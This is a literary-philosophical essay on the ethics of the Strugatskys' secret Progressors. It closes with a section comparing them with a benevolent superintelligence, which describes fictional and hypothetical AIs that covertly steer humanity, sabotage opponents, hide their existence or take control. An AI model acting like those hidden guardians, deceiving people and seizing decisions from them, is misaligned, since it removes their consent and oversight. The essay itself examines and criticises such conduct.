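Kant adds that a maxim which needs publicity to succeed agrees with right. Sharing knowledge fits this description. An agent who wanted people to boil their water, for example, would have to tell as many of them as possible why. They could then try it, argue about it or ignore it. Openness lets people see what they are getting, but it does not make knowledge safe, as Father Kabani found when Reba took over his inventions.

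The philosopher Sissela Bok applies a similar idea to private life in "Lying" (1978). She asks liars to consider the lie from the position of the person they deceive, and to ask whether they could openly defend their excuse to reasonable people. She is wary of lies told for other people's good, because the liar is usually the only judge of how necessary they are.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that such a lie may make it harder for a person to get what he wants without his noticing the obstacle. A threat also makes an option worse, but the person can see this. If Kira agrees to go home with Rumata, she is agreeing to a sea voyage, but he means to take her off the planet for good. Mill asks for "free, voluntary, and undeceived consent", and she cannot give it until he tells her where they are going.

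### Gods or targets

The best defence of secrecy is that openness would do more damage. Šindelář notes that Progressors hide partly because the locals may be hostile to strangers, and that only a few gifted scientists and trusted political leaders learn who they are. A known agent in Arkanar would become a target for Reba or be taken for a god, as Rumata was even by Arata. A kingdom that learned of Earth might stop its own research and politics to wait for instructions. An agent who wants a society to keep its own history therefore has a good reason to hide who he is.

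One argument against secrecy is that people cannot correct a helper's mistakes if they do not know he is helping. If Rumata had been honest with the four helpers who died, they might have suggested a better way into Tata's prison or refused to go. The agents also missed the monks' swords, which somebody in the port might have mentioned if an agent had openly asked about the Order.

A rough calculation suggests when each consideration should win. Suppose the agents make one decision a year that affects the whole kingdom, and one in five is a mistake that costs 100 lives a year until somebody corrects it. If they work openly, the locals complain and the agents correct the mistake after one year. If they work secretly, it takes them ten. Each year of secret work then adds an expected

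0.2 × 100 × 9 = 180

deaths. Suppose also that revealing themselves would start a panic or a war that killed 9,000. Secrecy would be better for any programme shorter than 50 years, and worse for a longer one.

These numbers are invented, and agents who are good at noticing their own mistakes could stay hidden for longer. But the harm from an announcement comes mostly at the beginning, while uncorrected mistakes keep accumulating. The defence of secrecy is therefore strongest for a short rescue and weakest for an Institute that plans centuries ahead.

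The danger of becoming a god justifies less secrecy than the Institute practises. An agent can conceal where he comes from, what he is trying to do, or how he does it, and the danger comes almost entirely from revealing the first. Rumata could pass as a rich foreigner and still tell his helpers that he wanted to save scholars and would pay for it. Influence can also work when people know about it. Dworkin cites a 2014 study of end-of-life care in which a default option worked just as well when people knew that someone had chosen it for its effect. End-of-life care is very different from Arkanar, but the Institute seems never to have tried even this much openness.

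### Consent that nobody gave

A helper who has not asked for consent can say that people would have given it. Mill's example in *On Liberty* is a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a bystander may seize him without really infringing his liberty, because he does not want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is only risky, the bystander may only warn him, unless he is a child or not in his right mind.

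Having no time to ask justifies dragging a stranger away from Reba's soldiers before explaining anything, but it does not justify putting Budakh to sleep once he is out of prison, when the agents have time to talk to him. It justifies the long-term programme even less, because the people running it expect to work in Arkanar for centuries.

Defenders of the programme need a looser standard of consent, in which people count as consenting if they would agree given suitable knowledge and motives. Kant similarly regards a law as just if a whole people could possibly agree to it, even if they would refuse at present. He thinks a hereditary ruling class fails this test, so Arkanar's constitution is unjust by his standard. The Institute might claim that it is only leading the kingdom towards laws that everyone could accept.

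But Kant is telling a lawmaker how to frame laws fairly, and he rules out happiness as their basis. He does not say that a foreigner may act on this imagined agreement. The appeal to suitable motives is also dangerous, because if the people of Arkanar count as suitably motivated only when they want what communists want, they will agree to communism by definition, and the helper will have learned nothing about them.

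Actual thanks afterwards may justify an intervention better than imagined consent does, since a patient who wakes up cured and grateful gives the surgeon some evidence that he was right to operate. But a poll of the survivors will be too favourable, because the people an intervention kills cannot thank or blame anyone. Kant lists "act and make excuses" among the maxims of dishonest politicians, who find it easier to justify a success afterwards than to give reasons beforehand and wait for objections.

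Approval is weakest as evidence when the intervention has changed what people value. It is evidence that the help was good only if people would have been less likely to approve of bad help. Suppose 95 per cent of patients approve of an operation that helped them and 19 per cent approve of one that harmed them. One patient's approval then makes the odds that the operation helped five times as high. Now suppose the satellites make everyone in Arkanar love their new character. They would approve whether the change was good or terrible, so their approval is no evidence that it was good.

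Any upbringing has some of this effect, but a child has to grow up with some values, whereas the adults of Arkanar already have theirs. A helper who has changed people's values could learn more from those who have moved out of his reach, or who can undo the change and choose not to, but the satellites would leave no one in either position.

| Kind of help | Benefit | Consent | Publicity |
|---|---|---|---|
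| Rescue of individuals | Large and quick, though helpers may die | Easy to presume in an emergency; the agent should ask as soon as he can | The agent can announce the principle and hide the details |
| Supply of knowledge | Potentially very large, with a risk of misuse | People can accept or ignore what he openly teaches; victims of misuse have no choice | Passes, and often works only in public |
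| Change of rulers | Uncertain, except where it stops a massacre | Arata asks for it; most people have had no chance to answer | A secret plan to remake the kingdom fails; an open mission to stop a massacre can pass |
| Change of character | Hard to judge, because the change alters the judges | None beforehand, and approval afterwards proves nothing | Earth could announce it and do it anyway, so passing would mean little |

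## Whom critics have taken the Progressor to stand for

Many critics of the Strugatskys have asked whom the Progressor represents more than whether his secret help is justified. Soviet censorship encouraged this, because readers knew that a writer might disguise an opinion about Moscow as a story about another planet. The critic Irina Kaspe, whom Gerhard cites, says that interpreters tend to decode the brothers' books as if they were political manifestos. Critics have interpreted the Progressor in several ways, some of them contradictory.

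### The exporter of revolution

Boris Strugatsky gave some support to the most literal identification in a 1999 remark quoted in Tereshchenko's *Tropes of Alterity in Soviet and Polish Science Fiction (1957-1992)* (2024). He recalled that when the brothers wrote "Escape Attempt", every politically educated Soviet citizen, themselves included, believed that an advanced society had to help a backward one along. The usual example was Mongolia, which according to Soviet propaganda had passed quickly from feudalism to socialism with selfless Soviet help. Two years after "Escape Attempt", the brothers gave the Institute a stricter doctrine, which forbids its agents in Arkanar to attempt a quick leap from feudalism to socialism.

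The closest match in the novels is the end of the war on Giganda in "The Kid from Hell". Dziuba points out that the war ends in revolution on both sides. The duke of Alai flees, mutinous soldiers kill the emperor, and both armies drop their weapons and go home. Kornei, the Progressor who looks after Gag, has files on the leaders' politics and private amusements, and one of his people has been running a royal household. Gag sees him talking to a senior imperial officer but doesn't reveal whether Kornei is persuading the man or blackmailing him. Dziuba's expectation that the two peoples will build communism in time, as Marxist theory would predict, is his own extrapolation, but the events in the novel look very much like a revolution made with foreign help.

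A Soviet film committee thought so too when it rejected the brothers' screenplay of the story, "The Fighting Cat Returns to Hell", in a report signed by Dmitrii Orlov. He objected that the script did not refute the false idea that people from Earth may interfere in another planet's affairs, which he called "exporting the revolution". He made the same objection to Gag's re-education, since Kornei keeps Gag on Earth against his will, and complained that the script left the Progressors under suspicion of espionage. But he also wanted the script to show which classes were fighting, because otherwise its opposition to war might turn into pacifism.

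Orlov's two demands are consistent if revolution is welcome only when the locals make it themselves. But the demands left the Strugatskys few options, because their heroes had to know which side was right and do nothing about it. An orthodox Marxist could make the same complaint about "Hard to Be a God", where communists under orders not to fight watch fascists murder people.

The film scholar Valerii Fomin quoted the report in 1989 as an example of censorship. He admired the Progressors as people who improve an archaic society, by force if necessary. Tereshchenko calls this the most naive reading of them and thinks Orlov understood the problem better. Tereshchenko has a point, even though Orlov was helping to suppress the script, because the agents do resemble spies and Gag has to build a gun to get home.

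Soviet criticism of the brothers was seldom purely literary. In 1972 Suvin surveyed their reception in 96 critical works, and he has since summarised the survey in a short note. Suvin (1972), in *Criticism of the Strugatsky Brothers' Work*, describes a conflict between a "cold" and a "warm" stream of criticism and sides with the warm one. The terms recall the German philosopher Ernst Bloch, who called the sober analysis in Marxism its cold stream and the hope in it its warm stream. Suvin thinks the episode is worth remembering because it shows how rulers blame and harass critical intellectuals. By Tereshchenko's account, the Siberian magazine "Baikal" also got into serious trouble after printing part of "The Snail on the Slope".

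The later books do not treat intervention as a simple duty. Dziuba notes that in "Beetle in the Anthill", scouts who discover signs of intelligent life are instructed to leave at once and erase every trace of their visit. Boris also said that Progressors are "not at all glib revolutionaries" who lead nations from one condition to another with an iron hand. He described them as people who feel ill if they do not try to change the world, and who try even though they know they will fail. This agrees with Mezhuev's view that the brothers were pessimists about outside help. Kornei does seem to succeed on Giganda, but Rumata is a poor exporter of revolution, since he funds Arata's rebellion while expecting it to fail.

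### The intellectual between the rulers and the crowd

Other critics look for the Progressor's counterpart inside the Soviet Union. Gerhard shows how much of Arkanar is drawn from Soviet life. Reba's case against the court physicians resembles the Doctors' Plot of 1953, in which the authorities accused prominent doctors, most of them Jewish, of planning to kill Stalin. Even the paperwork Rumata faces at the torture tower when he asks for Budakh's release would have been familiar to anyone who had dealt with a Soviet office.

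These parallels show that the hunted scholars stand for the Soviet intelligentsia, but not that Rumata does. The literary scholar Mark Lipovetsky extends the comparison to the Progressors in a 2015 essay on what he calls the Progressor complex. In the passage Gerhard quotes, Lipovetsky says that intellectuals of the 1960s recognized in the Progressors "charming metaphors" of their own situation, in which each felt like an educated person in a cultural desert, trying to modernize the people around him. Tereshchenko also reads the Progressor as representing the intelligentsia's relations with both the authorities and the masses.

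Readers who worked at Moscow institutes could easily see themselves in the young staff of the Strugatskys' Institute of Experimental History. Kozlov (2023), in *Преобразование идеологических парадигм в творчестве братьев Стругацких* ("The Transformation of Ideological Paradigms in the Work of the Strugatsky Brothers"), describes a new educated class that grew up with the expansion of Soviet science after Stalin's death. He calls its members "junior research fellows", whether or not they worked in laboratories. Most of them believed in progress and still wanted to build communism, but in freedom. The Strugatskys said they had been writing about a country of such people, who valued "adventures of the spirit" above everything.

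A Soviet intellectual who saw himself as a Progressor would have been flattering himself. An editor or physicist was born in the society he wanted to improve, queued in the same shops as his neighbours, and had no helicopter to rescue him if the police came. Rumata has unlimited gold, is the best swordsman on the planet, and can go home. An intellectual who thinks of himself as a Progressor can feel superior to his neighbours while also seeing himself as a victim of the state, and he may start to regard his fellow citizens as natives.

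Boris's own definition of the intelligentsia leaves less room for this snobbery. He defined it as having knowledge and wanting more, and its opposite as being ignorant and unwilling to learn anything outside a narrow range of needs. He wrote that some associate professors and members of the Writers' Union did not meet this standard and some workers did, but Rumata rarely looks for such people among Arkanar's workers.

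Gerhard concludes that the novel presents intellectuals as the main source of resistance to a fascist regime. Little in the plot supports this. Budakh is brave but sees no point in fighting the social order, and those who do fight it are the peasants and slaves in Arata's armies. Gerhard could answer that the brothers were urging their readers to resist rather than describing how scholars usually behave, but in that case they gave the call to resist to a man whose orders forbid him to follow it.

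The critic Mark Amusin sees resistance in Rumata himself, interpreting his attack on the palace as a rebellion against the laws of history and instructions from above. Gerhard agrees. This reading would understandably appeal to people who had received such instructions all their lives. But Rumata's disobedience makes nobody in Arkanar freer, and the people he kills did not give him his orders.

### Sakharov, Popov and the reformers of the 1990s

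"Progressor" has become an ordinary Russian word, and since the end of the Soviet Union commentators have applied it to real politicians. In 2001 the journalist Leonid Radzikhovskii called Andrei Sakharov a Progressor. Sakharov was a physicist who helped build the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later became the country's best-known dissident. Radzikhovskii compared him with Maxim Kammerer, who looks for the Centre of a totalitarian system to destroy it, and wrote that Sakharov had found the Centre and destroyed it.

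Radzikhovskii meant this as high praise, but Sakharov was almost the opposite of a Progressor. He signed his appeals with his own name, argued in public and was punished with years of internal exile. The comparison with Maxim might also have reminded some Russians of the disasters that Sikorski listed after the explosion, though Radzikhovskii seems not to have intended this. By 2001 Russians had lived through a decade of inflation and poverty.

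Gavriil Popov, an economist and the first freely elected mayor of Moscow, drew a stricter lesson in 2004. In his view, "Hard to Be a God" condemns every movement that tries to improve other people by force, including Leninism and Christianity. He thinks intervention is inevitable, but that those who carry it out must not have a drop of blood on their hands. He considers this rule as important for human beings as Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics is for machines.

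The comparison with Asimov's law undermines Popov's conclusion, because the law forbids a robot to injure a human being and also forbids it to let one come to harm through inaction. Rumata could obey Popov's rule by standing at a window while Reba's men burned people in the square, but he would break the second half of Asimov's law. Popov's rule is the Institute's own Problem of Bloodless Influence, which Rumata finds he cannot live by in the novel.

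The young economists who freed Russian prices in 1992 also invited comparison with the Progressors. Their leader, Yegor Gaidar, was married to Arkady Strugatsky's daughter. Like the Institute's historians, they had a theory about which historical stage should come next, and they believed people would have to endure a painful period to reach something better. But the reformers were citizens of the country they were changing. They held public office, and their opponents in parliament could attack them by name and help drive them from power. Rumata's critics in Arkanar could not do this because they did not know he was an agent from Earth.

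Tereshchenko divides post-Soviet critics into two camps. One admires the Progressor as a reformer of a backward society, and some of its members also approve of revolutionary violence or imperial expansion. The other sees a paradox in people who speak for freedom but use the methods of a dictatorship. Tereshchenko belongs to the second camp, which has the better case. But he also attributes to it the view that Progressors want power to get resources and satisfy personal desires. Boris Strugatsky did say that their urge to change the world is stronger than they are, but Rumata spends his gold to save other people's lives and takes nothing for himself.

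### Colonizers without a colony

Dziuba quotes a passage that is hard to reconcile with the image of Rumata as a selfless friend of the people. In it, Rumata thinks that nearly all the inhabitants of Arkanar are not yet human beings in the modern sense but semi-finished products, from which bloody centuries of history will forge proud and free people. Dziuba concludes that Rumata regards them as subhuman. European officials described their colonies in much the same way, and they too expected the process to take a very long time.

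Dziuba's conclusion is a little too harsh, because Rumata's opinion of the people of Arkanar changes with his mood, and in another mood he calls them his brothers. But colonial officials could also feel tenderness toward the people they ruled, and Rumata doesn't ask the locals what they want in either mood. The subjects of any empire could make the same complaint that Arata makes about visitors from the sky.

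Earth uses the planet for research, though it sends no settlers, collects no taxes and takes no minerals. Tereshchenko observes that the Institute is testing its theory of development by trying to reform the planet, and the agents call their work the Experiment. The Institute also films people who do not know they are being studied. This is much less harmful than a silver mine, but it gives the Institute its own reason to stay.

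The Progressor is closer to a missionary than to a governor in one respect, since a missionary may also give up a comfortable life for people he hopes to improve. But the Progressor lacks the missionary's great advantage of saying what he believes, which lets a villager listen to a sermon and walk away. The "civilizers" in Valentinov's "Planet of the Harpies" are cruder than either. When a tribal sorcerer tries to frighten them, they make trees fly, walk through fire unharmed and drop two deer from the sky. Rumata would find this vulgar, but it does let the tribe know that somebody powerful has arrived.

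The Strugatskys had imagined the colonial situation in reverse long before "The Waves Extinguish the Wind". In "Noon: 22nd Century", a character who does not fear a war with extraterrestrials says he fears that they will turn out to be immeasurably superior, and that humanity, so proud of the world it has made, will suffer an unprecedented humiliation. Earth's own visits could humiliate other societies in the same way. This suggests a kinder reason for the disguises than an imperial power usually has, since people cannot feel humiliated by a superior they do not know about.

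In "The Snail on the Slope", the Strugatskys side with the people in the way of progress. One half follows a bureaucracy that studies an alien forest and tries to master it. In the other half, Kandid, an employee of the bureaucracy, survives a helicopter crash and lives among the forest's villagers. Tereshchenko reads Kandid's scalpel as a symbol of a Progressor civilization's aggression and of its futility against something it cannot understand. But Kandid uses the scalpel to defend the villagers from creatures that serve the forest's new rulers, who regard the villages as obsolete. Without claiming to know where history is going, he refuses to help destroy the people who took him in. He is probably the least like a colonizer of the Strugatskys' stranded visitors.

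### The agent comes home

Yuri Nesterenko's charge that Noon Earth is itself fascist is easier to understand from the later books than from the early ones, where the cheerful scientists and kind Teachers make it sound absurd. Dziuba mentions that KOMKON-2 once held secret planet-wide military manoeuvres to find out whether Earth could repel an invasion by the Wanderers. It also watches people who might be working for them. In "Beetle in the Anthill", Maxim uses false identities to get information from his fellow citizens, as a Progressor would on another planet.

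Mezhuev compares Maxim Kammerer's superior, Sikorski, with Yuri Andropov, who headed the KGB for fifteen years before he led the Soviet Union. Kozlov sums up the same development in a chapter title that translates as "The Progressor becomes a counter-intelligence officer". This is literally true of Sikorski, who learned his trade among the tyrants of Saraksh. He spent much of his life there, where hesitating over a suspected agent could get a man killed, and he still acts that way on Earth.

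Sikorski's victim, Lev Abalkin, shows how far the habit has gone. He was one of several people who grew from containers found in an ancient sarcophagus, and Sikorski believed the Wanderers had left them there. Earth's officials therefore steered all of them into careers on other planets, which is why Abalkin had to become a Progressor. They never told him the reason. He came home to find out, and Sikorski shot him without hearing what he had to say.

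Tereshchenko connects such stories with the brothers' Jewish ancestry and suggests that a Wanderer can stand for a Jew whom society regards as a threat. Abalkin fits this reading quite well. He is under suspicion from birth, officials bar him from the career he wants, and nobody can say what he has done wrong. Tereshchenko also includes the Ludens, but they fit it badly. They are a hidden group with unusual powers who secretly experiment on everyone else, so as an allegory of the Jews they would confirm an old anti-Semitic fantasy.

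"The Waves Extinguish the Wind" adds evidence for and against Nesterenko's charge. Earth once required babies to undergo fukamization, a procedure that helps the human body adapt to its surroundings. Many people disliked it, and the government made it voluntary, which a fascist state would be unlikely to do. But some young parents now refuse it, and KOMKON-2 has investigated their refusal as a curious new phobia. A really free state would take less interest in them.

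Toivo wants to go much further. He tells his superiors that to fight Progressors they must behave like Progressors and give up some of the achievements of "higher humanism". He proposes measures ranging from undercover agents to the forced examination of people's minds. He hates Progressorship because of what he did on another planet, yet he thinks first of its methods when he believes Earth is in danger.

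This is a more serious criticism than the word "fascist". Noon Earth has no dictator or camps, and Bromberg can attack official secrecy for decades without going to prison. But it has a profession whose members learn to deceive people for their own good, and it cannot confine this skill to other planets. Soviet readers could understand the danger from their own security service, which worked both abroad and at home.

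### Can all these people be the same man?

The readings disagree most sharply about whether the Progressor stands for someone with too little power, the intellectual, or someone with too much, the colonizer or secret policeman. The novels partly settle this. Rumata often sincerely feels like a persecuted scholar, but what he can do in Arkanar puts him much closer to a colonial official. The intelligentsia reading therefore describes his emotions well but not his position.

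Some of the disagreement also reflects the order in which the books were written. Kozlov compares the Noon world with the portrait in Oscar Wilde's novel, which shows Dorian Gray's vices while his face stays young. The communist future still looks prosperous and brilliant, but each new book adds a stain, and Kozlov thinks the stains record the disappointment of the Strugatskys and much of their generation. A critic who starts from "Escape Attempt," where idealists want to bring freedom to strangers, will therefore see the Progressor differently from one who starts from "Beetle in the Anthill," where Sikorski carries a pistol.

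Boris more or less confirmed this. In an interview that Dziuba quotes, he said that the early Strugatskys believed devoutly and without doubt in a near communist future. The later ones had in a sense left that faith and thought more about themselves, as their heroes did. Dziuba notes that the party dropped its own promise at about the same time. The two changes were quite different, because the brothers still had the hope after they stopped trusting the party, which stayed in power.

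Boris wrote in 1991 that the world of Noon would be possible only if humanity developed and applied a "High theory of education". People would have to learn how to raise children who find their greatest pleasure in life in free creative work. Otherwise, every generation would repeat the one before it. He no longer expected the laws of history to produce the good society, and his programme did not require agents in disguise.

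He also resisted attempts to make the Progressor larger than life, saying that he and Arkady wrote about ordinary people in extraordinary circumstances and that Maxim was an ordinary man of his time. His remark is a reason to be cautious about matching each character to a public figure. Tereshchenko suggests that Lev Abalkin's surname may be a deliberate reference to the Soviet economist Leonid Abalkin, but the two have little in common except the name.

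### Two films without a way back

Directors who adapted "Hard to Be a God" also had to interpret Rumata. In Peter Fleischmann's 1990 version, according to a description Tereshchenko quotes, Rumata comes to lead an uprising, and the dictator is an ordinary, narrow-minded bureaucrat. Rumata thus does what Arata begged him to do in the novel, which makes him a more conventional hero and removes the question of why anyone with his power would refuse.

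The Russian director Aleksei German wanted to film the novel in 1968, but the project ended after the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia that August, which made a story about armed men in black arriving to restore order topical. He returned to it three decades later and died in 2013 with the film almost complete. His widow, Svetlana Karmalita, and their son finished it, and it came out the same year.

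German keeps the murder of the educated, the grey and black troops, the conversation with Budakh about what to ask of a god, and the death of the woman Rumata loves. He drops the prologue and epilogue, and with them the children, the forbidden road, the strawberries and any view of Earth. A narrator explains at the start that scientists came to this planet expecting a Renaissance that never came. For almost three hours, in black and white, the camera pushes through mud, smoke, entrails and crowds of people who stare into the lens. Rumata owns slaves and treats the people around him roughly, and he has been there so long that it is hard to tell how much of this is still disguise.

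In the novel, Kondor can defend patience by pointing to Earth, where history did eventually lead to a decent society. German's audience has no such proof, so Rumata's restraint no longer looks like a sacrifice for a better future, and the question of whether an advanced society may hurry a backward one along matters much less. The remaining problem is how one man should live among people he can neither help nor leave.

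The film also changes the ending. In the novel, Rumata's colleagues take him home, where his friends look after him and are a little afraid of him. In the film, the others from Earth find him among the corpses, and he stays behind. He has killed a great many people in the city and will have to live with the survivors. In the last scene he travels through the snow with his slaves, playing a wind instrument.

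## Why readers compare Progressors with a benevolent superintelligence

Critics have interpreted the Progressor as an exporter of revolution, a Soviet intellectual, a colonizer and a secret policeman. More recently, readers have compared the Progressor to a benevolent superintelligence, an artificial system far more capable than humans at almost every intellectual task. In both cases, a far more capable party with good intentions secretly changes people's lives without asking them. Hardly anyone has worked out this comparison in print, so it has to rest on this similarity and on other writers' stories about hidden helpers.

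### Who mentions the Strugatskys and AI together

People who mention the Strugatskys in discussions of AI are usually not comparing it with the Progressors. In 2016 the programmer Maciej Ceglowski gave a talk ridiculing the fear of superintelligence. He recommended the Strugatskys and the Polish writer Stanisław Lem as an antidote, but did not mention the Progressors. He thought that writers who had lived through war and dictatorship understood the limits of utopian thinking better than their Western colleagues. Farrell (2016), who does not mention the Progressors either, quotes the recommendation in *Frankenstein's Children*. He agrees with Ceglowski about philosophers and Silicon Valley but rejects his low opinion of English-language science fiction.

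*AGI on Humanity's Purpose*, published on a Russian self-publishing site on 24 August 2026, borrows a question from the Strugatskys: "What do we need ourselves for?" The writer asked three chatbots to answer it as an AGI, an artificial system at least as capable as a person, in no more than 300 words. GPT 5.6 Sol listed hypotheses, beginning with humanity's thermodynamic function. The question would suit a world in which a superintelligence had left people with little to do, but it isn't directly about secret help.

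Gavriil Popov came a little closer when he referred to Asimov's first law of robotics, though he had human reformers in mind. Smus connects Progressorship with Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which machines plan the secret missions. He is more interested in whether anyone can speed up progress, and finds the Strugatskys' answer more pessimistic than that of Banks or "Star Trek".

In *Artificial intelligence and humans*, the Russian scholars Sergeev and Sergeeva (2023) sort fictional AIs into five kinds, from the devoted friend to the open enemy. One variant is "paternalist AI", and their example is Multivac, a supercomputer in Asimov's stories that runs human society and only occasionally asks people for details. It has replaced general elections with an interview of one citizen, whom it chooses.

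Sergeev and Sergeeva also describe "crypto-hostile" AI, which hides that its goals differ from those of its makers. In a 2021 story by the Russian writer R. Ibatullin, a chatbot called Athena admits that machines still need people, but says that the machines will keep only a few thousand once they can maintain themselves. Until then, they will gently help the rest to destroy themselves. Sergeev and Sergeeva's scheme has no separate category for an AI that hides and means well, as a Progressor made of software would.

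Fourteen years before "Hard to Be a God", Asimov had already written about a benevolent superintelligence that secretly steers humanity. In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), four Machines plan the world economy. They deliberately cause small, puzzling production failures to ease their political opponents out of influential jobs. Susan Calvin, a robot psychologist, works out that the Machines now decide where humanity is going. She thinks they keep this quiet because the knowledge would hurt people's pride.

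### A protector that people can doubt

The closest modern counterpart is a scenario in the physicist Max Tegmark's book "Life 3.0" (2017), in which an AI becomes a "protector god". It knows nearly everything, can do nearly anything, and wants to make people as happy as possible. It intervenes only in ways that preserve their feeling of controlling their own fate, and it hides so well that many people doubt it exists. Tegmark offers this as one of a range of scenarios because he believes that nobody can predict the consequences of advanced AI, as Smolin (2020) observes in *Перспективы человека в эпоху технологической сингулярности* ("Human Prospects in the Age of the Technological Singularity").

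Such an AI would not risk exposure as Rumata does by using gold that is too pure. It could save a scholar by delaying a train or misplacing an arrest warrant, which would look like luck to anyone who investigated.

Tegmark's AI must let some preventable suffering happen to stay hidden, because a world without accidents or epidemics would give it away. He compares this with the British codebreakers at Bletchley Park, who knew about German submarine attacks in advance but acted on only some of this knowledge so that the Germans would not suspect. The AI also has to withhold most of its inventions, and people can have only those they can reinvent with a few hints.

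The Institute observes much the same restrictions as Tegmark's AI, but its agents would have less reason to hide if Arkanar could cope with the truth. Tegmark's AI can never reveal itself, because people are happier when they believe they are in charge.

This probably does not give people what they want. A father who secretly lets his daughter beat him at chess makes her happy for an evening. If she finds out years later, she will probably object despite the pleasure she had, because she wanted to win. Someone who wants people to govern themselves may likewise object to an AI that only makes them think they do. Tegmark's AI could truthfully reply that the daughter would have been happier if she had never found out, but that does not answer her complaint that she didn't really win.

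### The Culture's statistics

Banks's Culture, the subject of a series of novels that began in 1987, is a rich interstellar society without money or much law. Artificial intelligences called Minds run its ships and habitats and make most of its important decisions. Its Contact section deals with other civilizations, and a branch of Contact called Special Circumstances carries out the secret work, often among less advanced peoples.

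In "The Player of Games" (1988), Special Circumstances manoeuvres a champion player named Gurgeh into visiting a cruel empire that chooses its ruler through a complicated game. His success helps bring the empire down, as the planners had intended from the start. The empire's subjects never agreed to this, and Gurgeh didn't know the plan when he agreed to go. In the Noon Universe, Earth's officials similarly choose Lev Abalkin's career without telling him why.

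The Culture has an answer to the charge that outsiders cannot foresee the results of their meddling. According to an appendix to "Consider Phlebas" (1987), it can prove statistically that its interventions improve people's lives. This is a much better defence than the Institute's, which relies on a theory of history while its first experiments are still under way. If the Culture had helped a thousand planets and most were better off than similar planets it had left alone, Suvin's claim that history defeats such visitors would be hard to maintain.

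A programme of interventions can succeed almost every time and still do more harm than good. Suppose that 99 interventions out of 100 save ten million lives each and the other one starts a war that kills five billion people. That is a net loss of about four billion lives, or 40 million per intervention. The planners may not find this out for a long time. If each intervention has a 1 per cent chance of disaster, there is a 37 per cent chance that the first 99 will all go well.

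Banks wrote about such a disaster in "Look to Windward" (2000). The Culture interferes in the politics of the Chelgrians, hoping to end their rigid caste system, and causes a civil war that kills billions. The Culture then admits its responsibility, which the Institute never does in Arkanar, but too late to help those killed.

A statistical proof also needs planets that nobody has helped. In Banks's novella "The State of the Art" (1989), a Culture ship visits Earth in 1977, and the Minds decide to leave the planet alone as part of a control group. The method is sound, but people in prisons and famines go on suffering so that the Culture can be surer about its work elsewhere. Neither they nor Rumata's neighbours, who appear in the Institute's films, have agreed to be studied.

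Even an excellent record of intervention would not settle whether a society that has lost its religion and gained sixty years of life expectancy has improved. A statistician can count deaths, but somebody has to make that judgment, and in the Culture novels the Culture makes it by its own standards. The Culture's figures also do not answer Toivo Glumov's objection to good that nobody had asked for.

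### Which objections survive a better forecast?

Much of the case against Rumata depends on his ignorance. He cannot tell who will follow Reba, and his colleagues do not notice that the monks are carrying swords. A superintelligence that could predict such things would weaken this part of the case. In the earlier example of a killing that might stop a massacre or start a war, an agent who was 70 per cent sure should have held back, because the expected result was a net loss of 800 lives. If a system really was right 95 per cent of the time, the expected result would be a net saving of 700 lives.

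A single system would also avoid some of the accidents that come from having several agents. Maxim ruined Sikorski's plan for Saraksh because he did not know that Sikorski was from Earth. One AI with many copies could at least keep the copies informed about one another.

A good forecaster may still pursue the wrong goal. The economist Jakub Growiec makes this point about AI in *On Visions of a Good Future for Humanity* (2026), an essay that does not mention the Strugatskys. He thinks that every philosophy and religion is at best a simplified model of what humanity wants, and that people misuse it when they take it for the whole truth. In his view, the worst results came from doctrines that put consistency above self-correction, including Marxism–Leninism. The Institute used basis theory both to predict where Arkanar was going and to decide where it ought to go, and a machine could correct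 every error in the prediction while still being wrong about the goal.

A wiser helper does not make people less dependent, so Rumata's objection to free bread also applies to a benevolent superintelligence. In *The Apocalypse Is Near* (2025), Growiec supposes that a superintelligence sincerely cares for people and asks whether they would want to live with it. He points out that wages now limit inequality to some extent because everyone has two hands and one brain. If machines did all the work, they would also decide how large an allowance people get, and even how many people there should be.

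Secrecy would make the dependence worse in one respect. People who know that a guardian keeps the peace can prepare to do without it, but people under a secret protector god would credit their own diplomats. If the AI broke down, they would discover during their first real crisis that those diplomats had never settled one. The people of Giganda are in a milder form of this position after Kornei's colleagues end their war.

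Rumata refused to make everyone love knowledge because doing so would replace one mankind with another. Tegmark's AI tries to avoid this by steering events instead of changing people's characters. People would still quarrel, vote, invent things and write their own history books, but those books would be wrong about why anything important happened, like a history of Arkanar that described Rumata as just a rich dandy.

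Growiec expects that people would settle for an "illusion of agency" and become a superintelligence's "contented slaves". He also raises the best objection to his own complaint, that few people today feel they can influence the fate of the world, so they would have little to lose. But having a small share of power is different from having none. Voters decide an election together, even though a single vote hardly ever changes the result. If an AI arranged the result beforehand, each voter would lose almost no influence and would not notice the loss, but the voters together would lose all of theirs.

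### Consent from the people one might have been

Defenders of a hidden guardian can say that it would do what people would ask for if they understood more. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky developed this idea in detail in 2004 as coherent extrapolated volition, which he described as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and had grown up further together. An AI would work out which of these wishes people shared and act on them.

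This extends the Institute's imagined consent to all of humanity. Sergeev and Sergeeva point out that the AI would have to work out these wishes itself, perhaps from opinion polls or from what people write in the press and on social media. The AI would then decide what people really want, carry it out and judge its own success. Rumata does something like this at dinner with Budakh.

The idea of humanity's extrapolated wishes may be more useful for restricting a guardian than for licensing one. Growiec thinks the only good future with a superintelligence is one in which it pursues those wishes. But he also suspects, though he says he cannot prove it, that they include a refusal to lose control, so even a bloodless and well-meaning takeover might be a nightmare. If he is right on both points, an AI that understood people correctly and aimed to obey them would offer help they could refuse rather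 than rule them.

He may be wrong about what people want. Many happily hand over decisions to doctors, pilots and pension funds, and some might do the same with government. But it would still matter how they came to do it. Growiec expects that a handful of unusual people, such as the head of a technology company or a leading politician, will decide to switch on a superintelligence on everyone's behalf. The rest of humanity would then be in Arkanar's position before the AI had done anything, because someone else would have made the decision for them.

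### A helper nobody can bring home

The comparison is weakest where it depends on Rumata's character. He is a human who gets hangovers and who weeps and rages over people he has come to know. Leonid Gorbovsky explained Progressorship as grief over Earth's own past, and an AI has no such past. In this respect, an AI is much more like the Wanderers than like Rumata, since nobody on Earth knows what the Wanderers want or whether they understand people.

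The physics teacher L. A. Ashkinazi draws the opposite conclusion from the same fact. In *Искусственный – это естественно, или Против артифобии* ("The Artificial Is Natural, or Against Artiphobia", 2025), he argues that people are afraid of AI because they expect it to do the vile things they see other people do. But humans, he says, took part in their history and were shaped by it, while an AI only knows about it, and knowing has less influence than taking part. This is a fair reason not to expect revenge or greed from a machine, but it is also a reason not to count on the pity that kept Rumata from abandoning Arkanar.

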